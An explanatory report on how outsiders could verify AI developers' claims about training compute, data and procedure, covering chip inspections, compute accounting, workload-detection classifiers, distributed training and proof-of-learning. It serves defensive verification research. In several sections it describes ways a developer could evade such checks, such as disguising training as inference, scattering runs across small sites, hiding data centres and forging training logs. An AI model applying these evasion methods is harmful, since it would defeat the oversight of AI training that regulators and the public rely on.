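# Verifying claims about AI training data and training procedures when the developer may cheat

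## What is claimed, who checks it and how a developer could cheat

AI developers may state how much computing power a training run took, what data it used, or which safety tests their staff carried out before release. Customers and regulators mostly have to trust these statements. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that this trust rests on the reputation of well-known companies. It becomes harder to trust developers' claims as more developers appear, and rival states may not trust each other's claims at all.

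Researchers study how an outsider could check a developer's claims about its AI training data and procedures, including when the developer knows how the checks work and has something to hide. They call the developer the Prover and whoever checks the claim the Verifier. Most of the methods are still proposals or research prototypes.

### How a model is trained

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The developer collects text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds them to the model in batches. The model predicts each token in a batch from the ones before it, and the software measures how wrong the predictions were. The software then calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce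 the error. Each such update is called a gradient step.

OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the quantities involved. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the second stage of the model's training, which processed 50 billion tokens after a first stage of 4 trillion. The second stage took 23,852 updates, each on a batch of about 2.1 million tokens (512 chunks of 4,096 tokens). The order of the chunks was fixed by a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, so Banaei and colleagues could reconstruct it exactly. Every 1,000 updates, the software saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. The stretch of training between one checkpoint and the next is called a segment.

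Training on a large body of text is only the first stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full sequence for a later model from the same institute. The model trains on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and then on long documents. It next goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers, and preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the software adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training the largest version took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips. About nine of those days went on the later stages, which the team ran several times with different settings.

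Two parts of this sequence make a Verifier's job harder. In reinforcement learning, the run itself produces much of the text the model learns from, so the developer cannot hand over a finished dataset in advance. The developer also usually makes several attempts at the training run and discards most of them.

A training transcript is the full record of a training run. It contains the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. Someone who holds the transcript can repeat the run, but even an honest repetition produces slightly different weights because of small variations in the hardware.

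### Quantity, content and procedure

Claims about training concern quantity ("We trained this model with under 10^25 FLOP"), content ("Our training data contained no pathogen data") or procedure ("We tested every run before release"). A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at approximately 10^25 FLOP.

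Claims about the amount of computing used are the easiest to check from outside, because large amounts of computing leave physical traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the resources that go into AI by how specialised they are and how much space they take up. High-end AI chips are fairly specialised and fill data centres that draw a great deal of power. A training dataset takes up little space, and similar datasets are used in many smaller projects. Checking a limit on computing also doesn't require perfect accuracy, because a run that exceeds the limit by 2% is rarely a serious concern.

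A claim that the training data contains none of some type of content has no such tolerance. Baker and colleagues consider only rules that would take large amounts of compute to break. A rule about 90% of a leading model's training data is therefore within their scope, but a rule about 100% of it may not be, because a small computation could be enough to break it.

Without the training history, the Verifier can get some evidence of the training content from the finished model, but too little to support a claim about any one document. Banaei and colleagues tested this by inserting documents into the OLMo stage described above and comparing the result with the institute's own run, which had seen the same data except at the replaced positions. For documents inserted once, with one threshold for all sources and false alarms held to 1%, their main test caught 3.8% of the insertions. Their best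 variant, with a separate threshold for each type of source, caught 31.4%. No real auditor would have such a closely matched comparison model. Groups of documents are easier to detect than single ones, and 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection.

Procedure claims concern events and often their order, and the evidence for them tends to be records that the developer wrote. Training procedures are also hard to specify in advance. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training runs in scientific work, is designed around this difficulty. The procedure for an ordinary computing task can be fixed before the task begins, but a scientist who trains a model typically does not know the final design or settings until some training has been tried. The framework therefore fixes only a few things at the start, such as the dataset and what the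 finished model must achieve, and records a candidate procedure after the scientist has explored.

### Who checks, and against what kind of cheat

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) distinguishes domestic from international oversight. In domestic oversight, a government checks companies on its own territory and can fine or prosecute them. In international oversight, states check each other, directly or through an international body, and the Prover may be a government that can call on hackers and chip engineers. In both settings the Prover has legitimate secrets. Weights, data and code are very valuable, so every Prover may refuse a check that requires handing them all over. Choi and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming a Verifier who can be trusted with everything.

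How strong a check must be depends on what the Prover is willing to do to cheat. Cryptographers traditionally considered two types of adversary: the semi-honest, who follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, and the malicious, who may do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell added a type in between, the covert adversary, who will break any rule but does not want to be caught. They had in mind business, political and diplomatic settings, where being caught damages a party's reputation. Shavit models the AI developer as a covert adversary, as do Choi and colleagues.

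Aumann and Lindell require a protocol against a covert adversary to give anyone who cheats at least a fixed chance of being detected, which they call the deterrence factor and write as ε. The protocol need not make cheating impossible. In their protocol, one party sends the other a scrambled program and could rig it. If the sender has to supply ten copies and the receiver opens all but one, chosen at random, a single rigged copy escapes detection only if it is the unopened one, so ε = 9/10. This factor is conditional on cheating, so if a party cheats in one run out of a hundred, no audit can catch it more often than that. Detection probability is also conditional throughout this subject, and means the chance that an audit finds at least one sign of a violation, given that the violation exists.

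Whether 90% is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose successful cheating brings a gain G and exposure costs a loss L. Cheating then pays on average only if

(1 − ε)G > εL.

At ε = 0.9, any penalty larger than a ninth of the gain G removes the incentive to cheat, but at ε = 0.1 the penalty must exceed nine times G. This is reassuring if the developer is a company that depends on its reputation, but much less so if it is a state that expects a military advantage from a secret model, because G may then be larger than any penalty other states can impose.

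An adaptive adversary is a Prover who knows the audit rules, but not the random draws, and designs the violation to evade them. A realistic opponent is both adaptive, which refers to what the Prover knows, and covert, which refers to what the Prover wants. In Shavit's proposal for monitoring chips, for example, the chips would occasionally record the weights in their memory. They would have to do this at random moments, because a Prover who knew the schedule could swap in innocuous weights just before each recording.

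According to *SciCheck*, such a Prover might train on forbidden data, tamper with an otherwise normal run (for instance, by reversing the sign of gradients), or skip the training and invent a result. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) assumes that the opponent can control the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage. A spoof is a false transcript that a Prover builds to pass verification.

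### Commitments

Liu and Sharma do assume that their opponent cannot break standard cryptography, and much of the field relies on the same assumption when it uses commitments. To make a commitment, the Prover passes a file through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint. The Prover gives the Verifier the fingerprint and keeps the file. If the Verifier later demands the file, it recomputes the fingerprint and checks that the two match. A developer can therefore keep a dataset private for months but cannot alter it undetected.

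A commitment is useful mainly because of when it is made. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for customers who pay someone else to train a model, the provider first commits to the course of the training and to the final model. A random draw then selects the parts that a committee will re-run. If the draw came first, the provider could do honest work on the selected parts and fake the rest. Liu and Sharma's scheme makes commitments during the run. Each update adds a record of the data, the weights and the optimizer's internal state (the running quantities that help set the size of each step), and each record is tied to the one before it, so a later alteration breaks the chain.

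A Prover can commit to a false dataset as easily as to a real one, and the fingerprint will still match. The Verifier therefore still has to find out whether the model was trained on the committed dataset.

### What was done, and what was never done

"We ran this safety test on this model" is a positive claim, and good evidence of the one event settles it. "We never trained a model on pathogen data" is a negative claim. No single event proves it, and Shavit's approach is to prove it partly by establishing which training runs did take place. That works only if the list of runs is complete. Completeness here means assurance that the Prover left nothing relevant out. (Cryptographers, including Liu and Sharma, use the same word for something else, namely that an honest Prover always passes.)

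Baker and colleagues build their scheme on this distinction, which they took from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency checks whether a state's nuclear declarations are correct and whether they are complete. For AI, the Prover declares its large computing clusters and what it used them for. The Verifier aims to show that the declared uses are true and compliant, and that there are no undeclared uses. Each of these goals splits in two.

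| Subgoal | What the Verifier must establish | How a Prover could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses happened as declared | Declare a clean dataset, train on another |
| 1.B | Declared uses comply with the rules | Declare the real dataset and hope that nobody notices the pathogen sequences in it |
| 2.A | Declared clusters did no large undeclared work | Run a secret job on known chips |
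| 2.B | No large undeclared clusters exist | Train in a hidden facility |

If all four subgoals are met, it follows that no large-scale use of compute broke the rules. A rational Prover will cheat where detection is least likely, so the regime is only as strong as its weakest subgoal. If it catches violations with 95% probability at three subgoals and 20% at the fourth, its chance of catching such a Prover is roughly 20%. Baker and colleagues note an exception, since a Prover might spread small violations over several subgoals and let them add up.

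Narrower claims require less. A positive claim requires only 1.A, and a cap on how much computing power someone may own requires only 2.B, because it does not matter what the chips were doing. A developer could still evade 2.B. Wasil and colleagues list ways to detect secret data centres alongside ways to avoid detection, including putting the building underground and pumping its heat into a large body of water.

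The claim "under 10^25 FLOP" is also negative, because it means that no further compute went in. But an omission would have to be large to matter, and a large one requires many chips running for a long time. Completeness is therefore easier to verify for the amount of compute than for the content of the training data.

### Three answers for one claim about data

To verify a claim that a model was trained on no pathogen data, a checker must establish that the developer trained it on the declared dataset, that this dataset contains no pathogen data, and that the developer used no other data.

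The three questions can be answered to different degrees for Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) state that they trained only on openly available data, honoured website owners' refusals to have their pages collected, and excluded material under restrictive licences. They publish the list of datasets, the code and the major intermediate checkpoints. Anyone can search the published data for violations, which answers the second question about as well as anyone could ask. A Verifier with enough computing power can use the checkpoints and code to begin to answer the first. The third remains open for any developer, however forthcoming, because a published list cannot show what is missing from it.

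The missing part can also be very small. Banaei and colleagues inserted several thousand documents totaling 67.3 million tokens, or 0.135% of a stage that was itself a small fraction of the model's training. Compute accounting accurate to within 1% would not have detected them. Liu and Sharma accordingly treat "was this sample in the training data?" and "was this sample kept out?" as separate queries.

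### The arithmetic of sampling

Checking everything is usually too expensive. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that repeated every training run in full would spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Most audits therefore cover only a random sample of chips, segments or documents.

Suppose a fraction q of the items is tainted. One random draw misses the tainted items with probability 1 − q, and n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

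1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 10% and 22 draws, the chance of drawing no tainted item is 0.9^22, or about 0.098, so the audit catches at least one about 90% of the time. The total number of items does not affect this, so 22 draws work as well for a million items as for a thousand, provided that a tenth of them are tainted.

An adaptive Prover will make sure that a tenth of them are not. At q = 1%, the same 90% chance of detection takes 230 draws, and at q = 0.1% it takes about 2,300. For small q, the audit needs roughly 2.3/q draws, so a violation one-tenth the size takes ten times as many draws to detect.

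The rule also assumes that the Verifier recognises every tainted item it draws. If it recognises only half of them, q is effectively halved, and the chance of finding one in 22 draws falls from 90% to about 68%. The rule also assumes that the Prover commits to the list of items before the draws are made, and that the tainted items are on that list. Shavit's formula for chip inspections extends the rule to include the chance that an inspected chip has recorded anything incriminating. For rare documents in a training corpus, q can be so small that random sampling alone is of little use.

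## Inspecting chips to verify how much compute was used

A large training run occupies many specialised chips for weeks or months, and Shavit's 2023 verification scheme relies on this. The Verifier keeps a register of the AI chips the Prover owns and regularly inspects a random sample of them. Software on each chip records traces of the training it was used for, and the Prover has to account for every trace the inspectors find.

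### From the chip to the inspector

The weights of a large model do not fit into one chip's memory, so developers split them into pieces called shards, spread over many chips. Each gradient step updates the shards, so a shard's contents depend on all the training up to that point. Two different runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same shard.

In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts the work at random moments, copies the shard of model weights and computes its hash. The Prover stores the copy, called a weight snapshot. The firmware either keeps the hash in memory that no other software can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. The hash commits the Prover to the snapshot, which the Verifier can demand later.

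Inspectors then draw chips at random from the register. They can travel to the data centre, or the Prover can send the servers to a neutral site. Inspectors check each chip's serial number against the register to confirm that the Prover still has the chip. They then read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit relies on most hardware attacks damaging the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from an inspector, because he does not expect the firmware to withstand a government with unlimited time to work on the chip.

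For every hash, the Prover must supply a training transcript that leads to the matching snapshot. The Verifier re-runs parts of the transcript to test whether it is genuine, and can then work out how much compute the run used. The Prover needs transcripts even for small runs, because a single shard does not show how large a run it came from. A Prover could disguise one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the Verifier can regenerate from a short seed.

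The register would begin at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at the 14-nanometre scale or finer, which efficient AI training requires. An international body could count the chips as they left these factories and follow each one through packaging and sale to its owner. If chips went missing on the way, the last holder would have to account for them.

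### How many chips to inspect

The Verifier does not have to find every chip that took part in a run, because a single incriminating snapshot is enough. Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC)(1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect per monitoring period | about 2,000 |
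| p | Detection probability the Verifier wants | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the run, in FLOP | 3.14 × 10^23 |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform per day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| T | Length of the run, in days | 30 |
| C | Number of chips the Prover owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tₘ | Length of the monitoring period, in days | 30 |

For example, a Prover might hide a training run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, among 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The run takes 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,630 days on one H100 at full speed, so 121 chips (0.121% of the Prover's stock) can finish it in a month. The firmware takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so each of those chips has a 95% chance (1 − e^(−3)) of holding at least one at the end of the month. A randomly drawn chip therefore has about a 0.115% chance of holding a snapshot from the run.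 This is the tainted fraction q in the sampling rule, so inspectors would have to check 2.3/q, or about 2,000, chips a month. That is 24,300 a year, almost a quarter of the Prover's chips.

A larger run is much easier to catch. The Prover would need about 3,800 chips for the month to carry out a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is close to the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The Verifier would have to inspect only 63 chips a month, or 771 a year.

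These figures apply only to training runs that reach 2H operations, the point from which Shavit guarantees detection. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove that a run reached H, because the Prover could have stopped the run right after the snapshot. To get the same assurance for a run that just reaches the legal limit, a Verifier has to set H at half the limit and inspect about twice as many chips.

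Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to catch a training run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, a 30-day window and a 90% chance of detection. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors; the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a more recent count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about twice the stock Shavit assumed. The number of inspections rises in proportion to the stock, so the same target would take about 470 inspectors if the average chip is as fast as he assumed.

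A Prover who knows the formula gains little by training on fewer chips for longer. Each draw is less likely to hit one of those chips, but the longer run goes through more rounds of inspection, and the two effects nearly cancel. Shavit calculated that making a run 100 times as long lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using many chips briefly, so that most of them hold no snapshot, makes detection more likely because the same total number of snapshots is spread across more chips.

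Collusion is more promising for the Prover. If ten companies each lend a few chips to a shared run, an audit of any one company covers only a small fraction of the run. A government could also force its companies to take part. The Verifier can respond by treating all chip owners as one and sampling from the world's stock, but this is practical only for detecting the largest runs. To catch a GPT-3-sized run among 10 million H100s, inspectors would have to check 2.4 million chips a year.

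### Why compute is the easier claim

The tainted fraction in Shavit's formula has a minimum because a violation has to exceed H, which the rule fixes. The Prover can lower the fraction by buying more or faster chips, but these are expensive and should be listed on the register. Rules about the content of training data usually set no minimum size for a violation, so the tainted fraction of a corpus can be too small for random sampling to find.

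A Verifier who knows the number and speed of a Prover's chips can also calculate the most computation those chips could have done in a year, and subtract what the Prover has declared. Nobody can calculate a similar total for data, because there is no fixed stock of text that a developer must have drawn its training set from.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual summary of these advantages: compute is detectable, excludable (a state can keep advanced chips from a buyer) and quantifiable. The largest AI sites draw as much power as small cities, and Epoch AI's public database, *AI data centers*, tracks them using satellite images and building permits.

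None of this physical evidence shows what data a model was trained on. Shavit points out that training a model for a socially useful purpose takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. Two runs that differ only in their datasets would occupy the same building for the same number of days and draw about the same power. In his scheme, inspectors learn about the data only from the transcript, so verifying a claim about the data depends on whether the Verifier can recognise a false transcript.

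The size of a data centre also gives outside observers only a rough idea of how much compute a developer used. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much they use. AI companies rent much of their compute from cloud providers, sometimes under secret contracts. A Verifier needs access to records or to the machines to attribute the compute to a particular developer or run.

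### Accounting for chip-hours

Verifiers could also use compute accounting to check the total. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes it, the data centre lists what each chip did, the Verifier checks the entries, and the Prover then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If verified work accounts for 95% of these, 360,000 chip-hours remain, in which the chips could perform at most 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This accounting therefore rules out a secret training run of 10^25 FLOP in that month, but not one the size of GPT-3's. The Verifier also has to track the unaccounted chip-hours from month to month, because eight such months would be enough for 10^25 FLOP.

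It is hard to know how much work a chip did in an hour. Baker and colleagues estimate that the utilisation of AI chips, or the share of their theoretical speed they achieve, ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and programming. A power meter shows that a chip was busy, but not how many useful operations it performed. Baker and colleagues develop three ways to address this problem.

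The simplest method is to assume that the Prover's declared work ran efficiently. The Verifier counts the hours during which the chips were active, calculates how many hours the declared work should have taken, and treats any excess as unexplained. A declared run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s should take 5.6 million chip-hours at 50% utilisation and 7.0 million at 40%. If the Verifier assumes 50%, an honest developer that manages only 40% will have 1.4 million chip-hours that look suspicious. Allowing for 40% instead would let a dishonest developer that achieves 50% use those 1.4 million chip-hours for secret work, enough for about eight training runs the size of GPT-3's. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could assume a high utilisation and help honest developers to reach it.

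A Verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from the power draw. This requires knowing how much energy each operation took, which depends on the number format, the traffic to and from memory, the clock speed and the temperature. Training software often repeats a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the stored result. The repeated operations use power but do not count towards the model's training compute, so an honest developer appears to have done more work than it declared unless the Verifier allows for repetition. A dishonest developer could use any such allowance to hide undeclared work.

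The third way is to compare the detailed pattern of a chip's power draw with the pattern the declared work should produce. The Prover might finish the declared work in fewer hours while keeping the same power pattern, and nobody knows yet how feasible that is.

### Telling training from other work

Power patterns could also help distinguish training from other work, a problem Shavit left unsolved. AI chips do other jobs, such as climate modelling, and in 2023 he knew of no straightforward way for the firmware to detect whether a chip was being used for training. He would therefore exempt some chips from logging, so his guarantee covers only the chips that remain monitored. Most AI chips outside training do inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. A rule that limits training but permits inference needs a way to distinguish the two.

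Scher and Thiergart thought this would be difficult against a state trying to hide something. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had yet systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate disguise. Two teams have since done so, and their results favour the Verifier more than Scher and Thiergart expected.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a classifier to distinguish training from other jobs. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training. At that rate, a Verifier who monitored 10,000 non-training jobs would have about 300 to investigate.

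They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. To simulate a Prover who invents a new kind of disguise, they tested the classifier on each of 20 families of disguise after training it only on the others. On average it detected 92.2% of the disguised runs, but it detected fewer than 90% for five of the families and only 43% for the hardest. Training is hard to conceal because calculating gradients takes about twice as many operations as the prediction step, and inference needs only the prediction step.

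All these figures assume that the readings are genuine, but a Prover who runs the data centre could send the Verifier a recording of innocent work instead. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) therefore uses a separate probe, clamped around the power cables of an H200 (a successor to the H100), to sample the current 10 million times a second. From five seconds of signal, a classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a dip in power draw when the chip updated the weights.

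Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of making training look like inference, testing the classifier on each after training it on the other three. It caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed, and scattered the brief updates among stretches of real inference. The classifier caught this one in 48–88% of cases. An extra rule that looks for the dip in power raised the figure to 98% or more, but Gargiulo and Kulp added the rule after seeing the attack, and a real Prover would then look for a way around it.

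However, the four methods of disguise slowed training by 28% to 69%, so the Prover would need between 1.4 and 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same run. The extra chip-hours would leave more snapshots for inspectors to find and a larger gap in the ledger. The experiment's main weakness is that all the measurements come from one chip. An auditor would also have to install the probe inside the Prover's data centre and probably stay there to make sure that nobody interferes with it.

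### Training on scattered chips

Inspectors and probes can only reach chips the Verifier knows about. Developers normally put all the chips for a run in one place, because they must exchange huge amounts of data after every gradient step. A newer family of methods, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), greatly reduces this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites combine their changes over the internet.

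Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated how far a developer could get by splitting training across small sites. He used the strictest limit he found in any proposal, which comes from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The simulated developer stays within this limit at every site, connects the sites at 100 megabits per second (an ordinary household speed), and trains for up to two years.

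| Threshold passed (FLOP) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Compute for an equally good model in one efficient cluster (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column shows what the developer loses by scattering a run across small sites. These sites have little memory, so they can hold only a fairly small model, and training a small model on ever more data brings diminishing returns. A developer who scatters a run of 10^26 FLOP gets a model that a single cluster could match with about a fifth of the compute. The estimates in the upper rows have better support than those in the last row, because the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and Rahman fitted his main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of the model.

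Even so, the cases in the first two rows are a serious problem for any regime that looks for large buildings. A company could exceed the EU's threshold with 34 small rooms full of chips. Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would expose it, since each site needs less than 40 megabits per second and can disguise its traffic pattern. Scher and Thiergart proposed limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips, leaving enough for answers to users but too little for training. To stop training that uses DiLoCo, the limit would have to be far tighter than for ordinary training.

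Scattered training weakens Shavit's scheme much less, because his inspectors sample chips rather than buildings. The 34 sites hold 544 chips. If these were on the register of a Prover with 100,000 chips, the 63 inspections a month from the earlier example would total about 1,500 over two years, and about eight of them would check chips used in the run. Scattered training is also inefficient, so it needs more chips than a normal run, which makes it harder to keep all of them off the register.

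Rahman therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves, rewarding whistleblowers, and limiting how much memory an unregistered site may have. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, estimates that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites under such a memory limit. The sites would need visits from technicians, any of whom could report the network.

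### Chips that nobody has registered

A register that starts at the factory does not cover the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. Older chips may also lack the security features that Shavit's firmware needs. His scheme can reliably catch only training runs too large to be done on the untraced chips and any that lack these features.

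To find unregistered chips, a Verifier has to find the buildings they are in. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how this becomes harder as the buildings get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs rows of cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. A program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four that were smaller.

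A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days at 40% utilisation. These detection estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The draft treaty contains a more optimistic estimate, that intelligence services would be able to locate sites of about 10,000.

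The largest amounts of compute would be very hard to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could put the equivalent of 100,000 H100s on the seabed, but only under unusual conditions, and that maintenance might reveal them. Data centres in mines and excavated caverns would be easier to maintain and to build in secret, but perhaps easier to detect once built.

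### Falling compute needs

A fixed compute threshold misses increasingly capable models over time, because developers learn to train equally good models with less compute. Rahman uses an estimate that pretraining becomes about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in two years. To keep catching models of that quality, a Verifier would then have to inspect about nine times as many chips, or roughly 7,000 a year in the earlier example of 100,000 H100s.

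This makes inspections of registered chips more expensive, but they still work. The search for hidden sites fails once the necessary chips fit into an ordinary building, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be the first part of a verification regime to break down. Shavit responds that the training runs of greatest concern are those at the frontier, which have kept growing. That is a good reason to rely on inspections for rules about the most advanced models, but not for a rule against a particular dangerous capability, which developers can reach with less compute every year.

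### How ready the methods are

Shavit's scheme is still a design, which he presented as a set of problems to solve. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud providers' billing records, which already show how many chip-hours each customer bought, are usable now, as is power monitoring, but only for coarse detection. Counters that would reliably record the operations on a chip still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and the firmware interfaces that expose them were not built to resist tampering. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

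Some laws already impose duties based on training compute. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and California's SB 53 applies above 10^26. A US executive order also required reports above 10^26 until the government revoked it in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary testing. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the US and Britain all depended on developers' self-reported figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

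## Re-running parts of a training run

Shavit's inspectors need a way to tell whether a training transcript is genuine. They could repeat the declared computation and check whether it gives the declared result. Repeating a whole run takes as much compute as the original, so researchers have looked for ways to re-run only parts of it.

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the scheme that most later work starts from. Jia and colleagues wanted to settle who had trained a possibly stolen model, and to check the work of outside computers that do part of a training job.

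During training, the Prover keeps a log of the weights after every k steps, the list of examples in each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The Prover encrypts the log for the Verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The hashes commit the Prover to the data.

The Verifier first checks that the starting weights look like random draws from the distribution the Prover named. Otherwise a thief could present a stolen model's weights as a random starting point. The statistical test for this is sensitive. On the two networks Jia and colleagues tried, it rejected weights after an average of seven training steps for one and one step for the other. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.

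The Verifier then picks a segment, loads the weights logged at its start and repeats the k steps with the logged data and settings. The segment passes if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ,

where W′ is the Verifier's result, W is the next logged checkpoint, d is the distance between two sets of weights, and δ is the tolerance.

### Why the comparison needs a tolerance

Two chips rarely produce exactly the same weights. Computers round numbers to a fixed length, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digits of the sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 give slightly different answers. A chip splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of chip split them differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same image classifier on three types of Nvidia chip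 with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Its accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 90.7%.

These differences grow during training. Jia and colleagues measured them on ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, using CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny training pictures. They expressed the distance between the repeated and logged weights as a percentage of the distance between two models trained independently from different random starting weights. This figure was at most about 0.1% when they repeated a single step and about 96% when they repeated the whole run of 78,000 steps, so the full repetition ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would.

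The Verifier therefore has to restart from a logged checkpoint for each segment, and the segments have to be short. The tolerance must be larger than the biggest error in honest re-runs but well below the distance between unrelated models. Software settings that force a chip to work in a fixed order reduced the whole-run gap to 57% for ResNet-20, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not reduce the gap for the larger ResNet-50.

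### Forging a log

Jia and colleagues counted a spoof as successful only if it took less computation than honest training, and they argued that their scheme prevented this. For example, a thief who worked backwards from the finished weights would need at least one gradient calculation for every step and so would save no computation.

Zhang and colleagues contradicted them the same year in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. Their forger has a model's final weights but no log. The forger draws a straight line from random starting weights to the final weights and uses points along it as false checkpoints, spaced so closely that neighbours lie within the tolerance δ, then alters the training images until they produce almost no gradient. When the Verifier re-runs a segment on these images, the weights hardly move, so the result is within δ of the next false checkpoint.

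Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included all the original designers of proof-of-learning, tested this attack in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* and found that it worked only against weak settings. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures with 100 categories, Zhang and colleagues had used segments of 100 steps and a tolerance of a tenth of the distance between unrelated models. When Fang and colleagues made both ten times smaller, the attack failed. The Verifier chooses these settings and could choose stricter ones.

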